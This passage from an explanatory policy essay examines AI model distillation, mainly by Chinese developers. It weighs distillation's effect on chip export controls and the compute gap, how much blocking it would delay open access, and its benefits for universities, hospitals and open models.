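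The estimate assumes that the open-weight model has no other way to reach the same ability. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. Raschka puts it about six months behind the frontier, or three months behind Kimi. If Amazon stayed that close, anyone could download an American model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi's release, even if every Chinese model disappeared. Stopping Chinese distillation would then delay open access by about three months at most.

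This limit comes from two models and a general index, so it may not hold for a particular dangerous ability. It could also be too low. Wildeford and Bearman argue that American developers may justify riskier releases by pointing to similar Chinese models. If so, weaker Chinese models might make American companies more cautious.

Withholding a model is a surer way to gain time, but it costs the provider sales and makes honest customers wait too.

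Blocking distillation could also have a drawback for people who want American companies to slow down. mtslive, in *America First*, reasons that if Chinese developers depend on American models, slower American releases would slow those developers too, without a treaty. Cutting them off would encourage them to end that dependence, for example by paying Chinese experts to write training data, which Beren thinks they could easily do. By contrast, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how fast China could catch up during an American slowdown, and single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

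### Distillation and chip export controls

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines American controls on advanced chips because it lets foreign laboratories close the gap by other means. It also says that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well. The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the work.

When a distiller collects answers, the provider's chips do the computing. Interconnects describes API access as one of the few ways a company can get more computing power if it has money but can't buy enough chips, and as much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. The distiller still needs its own chips to train the student model, especially for reinforcement learning, where the student has to produce its own attempts. Anthropic's second claim is therefore weak when applied to collecting the answers,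 but much stronger when applied to turning them into a leading model.

Suppose an American company has ten times the computing power of a Chinese rival, and distillation makes the rival's computing power go three times as far. The effective gap is then about 3.3. If export controls halve the rival's chips, the gap doubles to 6.7. If the provider blocks distillation instead, the gap returns to 10. Both measures together raise it to 20. In this simple model, distillation offsets part of the effect of the controls, but a given percentage cut in the rival's chips widens the gap by the same factor with or without distillation.

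Chip export controls would do little, however, to stop a distiller that wants one narrow dangerous skill in a small model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters took about 622 processor-hours, compared with 1.2 million to train one in the usual way. Twenty-six processors could finish the distillation in a day, and no realistic export control would prevent that.

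### What wide access is good for

The same low cost is the main argument in favour of distillation. A university or start-up that can't afford 1.2 million processor-hours may be able to afford 622. A hospital could run a small distilled model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. The Allen Institute used distillation to help train Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training data, according to Epoch AI.

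Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. If distillation improved some of those models, American companies have benefited from it too.

Sokhansanj worries mainly about concentration of power. If leading companies could stop everyone else from learning from their models while still learning from their own users, the few with the most computing power and user data would pull further ahead. Beren adds that Western laboratories do something similar to distillation when they have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, though those experts agreed to the work and were paid for it.

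Wildeford and Bearman argue that American companies have to recover billions of dollars in training costs, and that rivals who copy capabilities without safeguards reduce everyone's incentive to invest in safety. These are good reasons to act against large, disguised distillation campaigns, but weaker reasons to restrict a university that distils a small mathematics model, since such a model threatens neither the provider's income nor public safety.

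Providers could act on this difference by reserving their strictest identity checks for the few subjects where a model's help could be dangerous. To choose those subjects, they need to know what distillation adds. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. If open-weight models already offer that help in a subject, restricting distillation there would burden honest users and delay the spread of dangerous capabilities very little.
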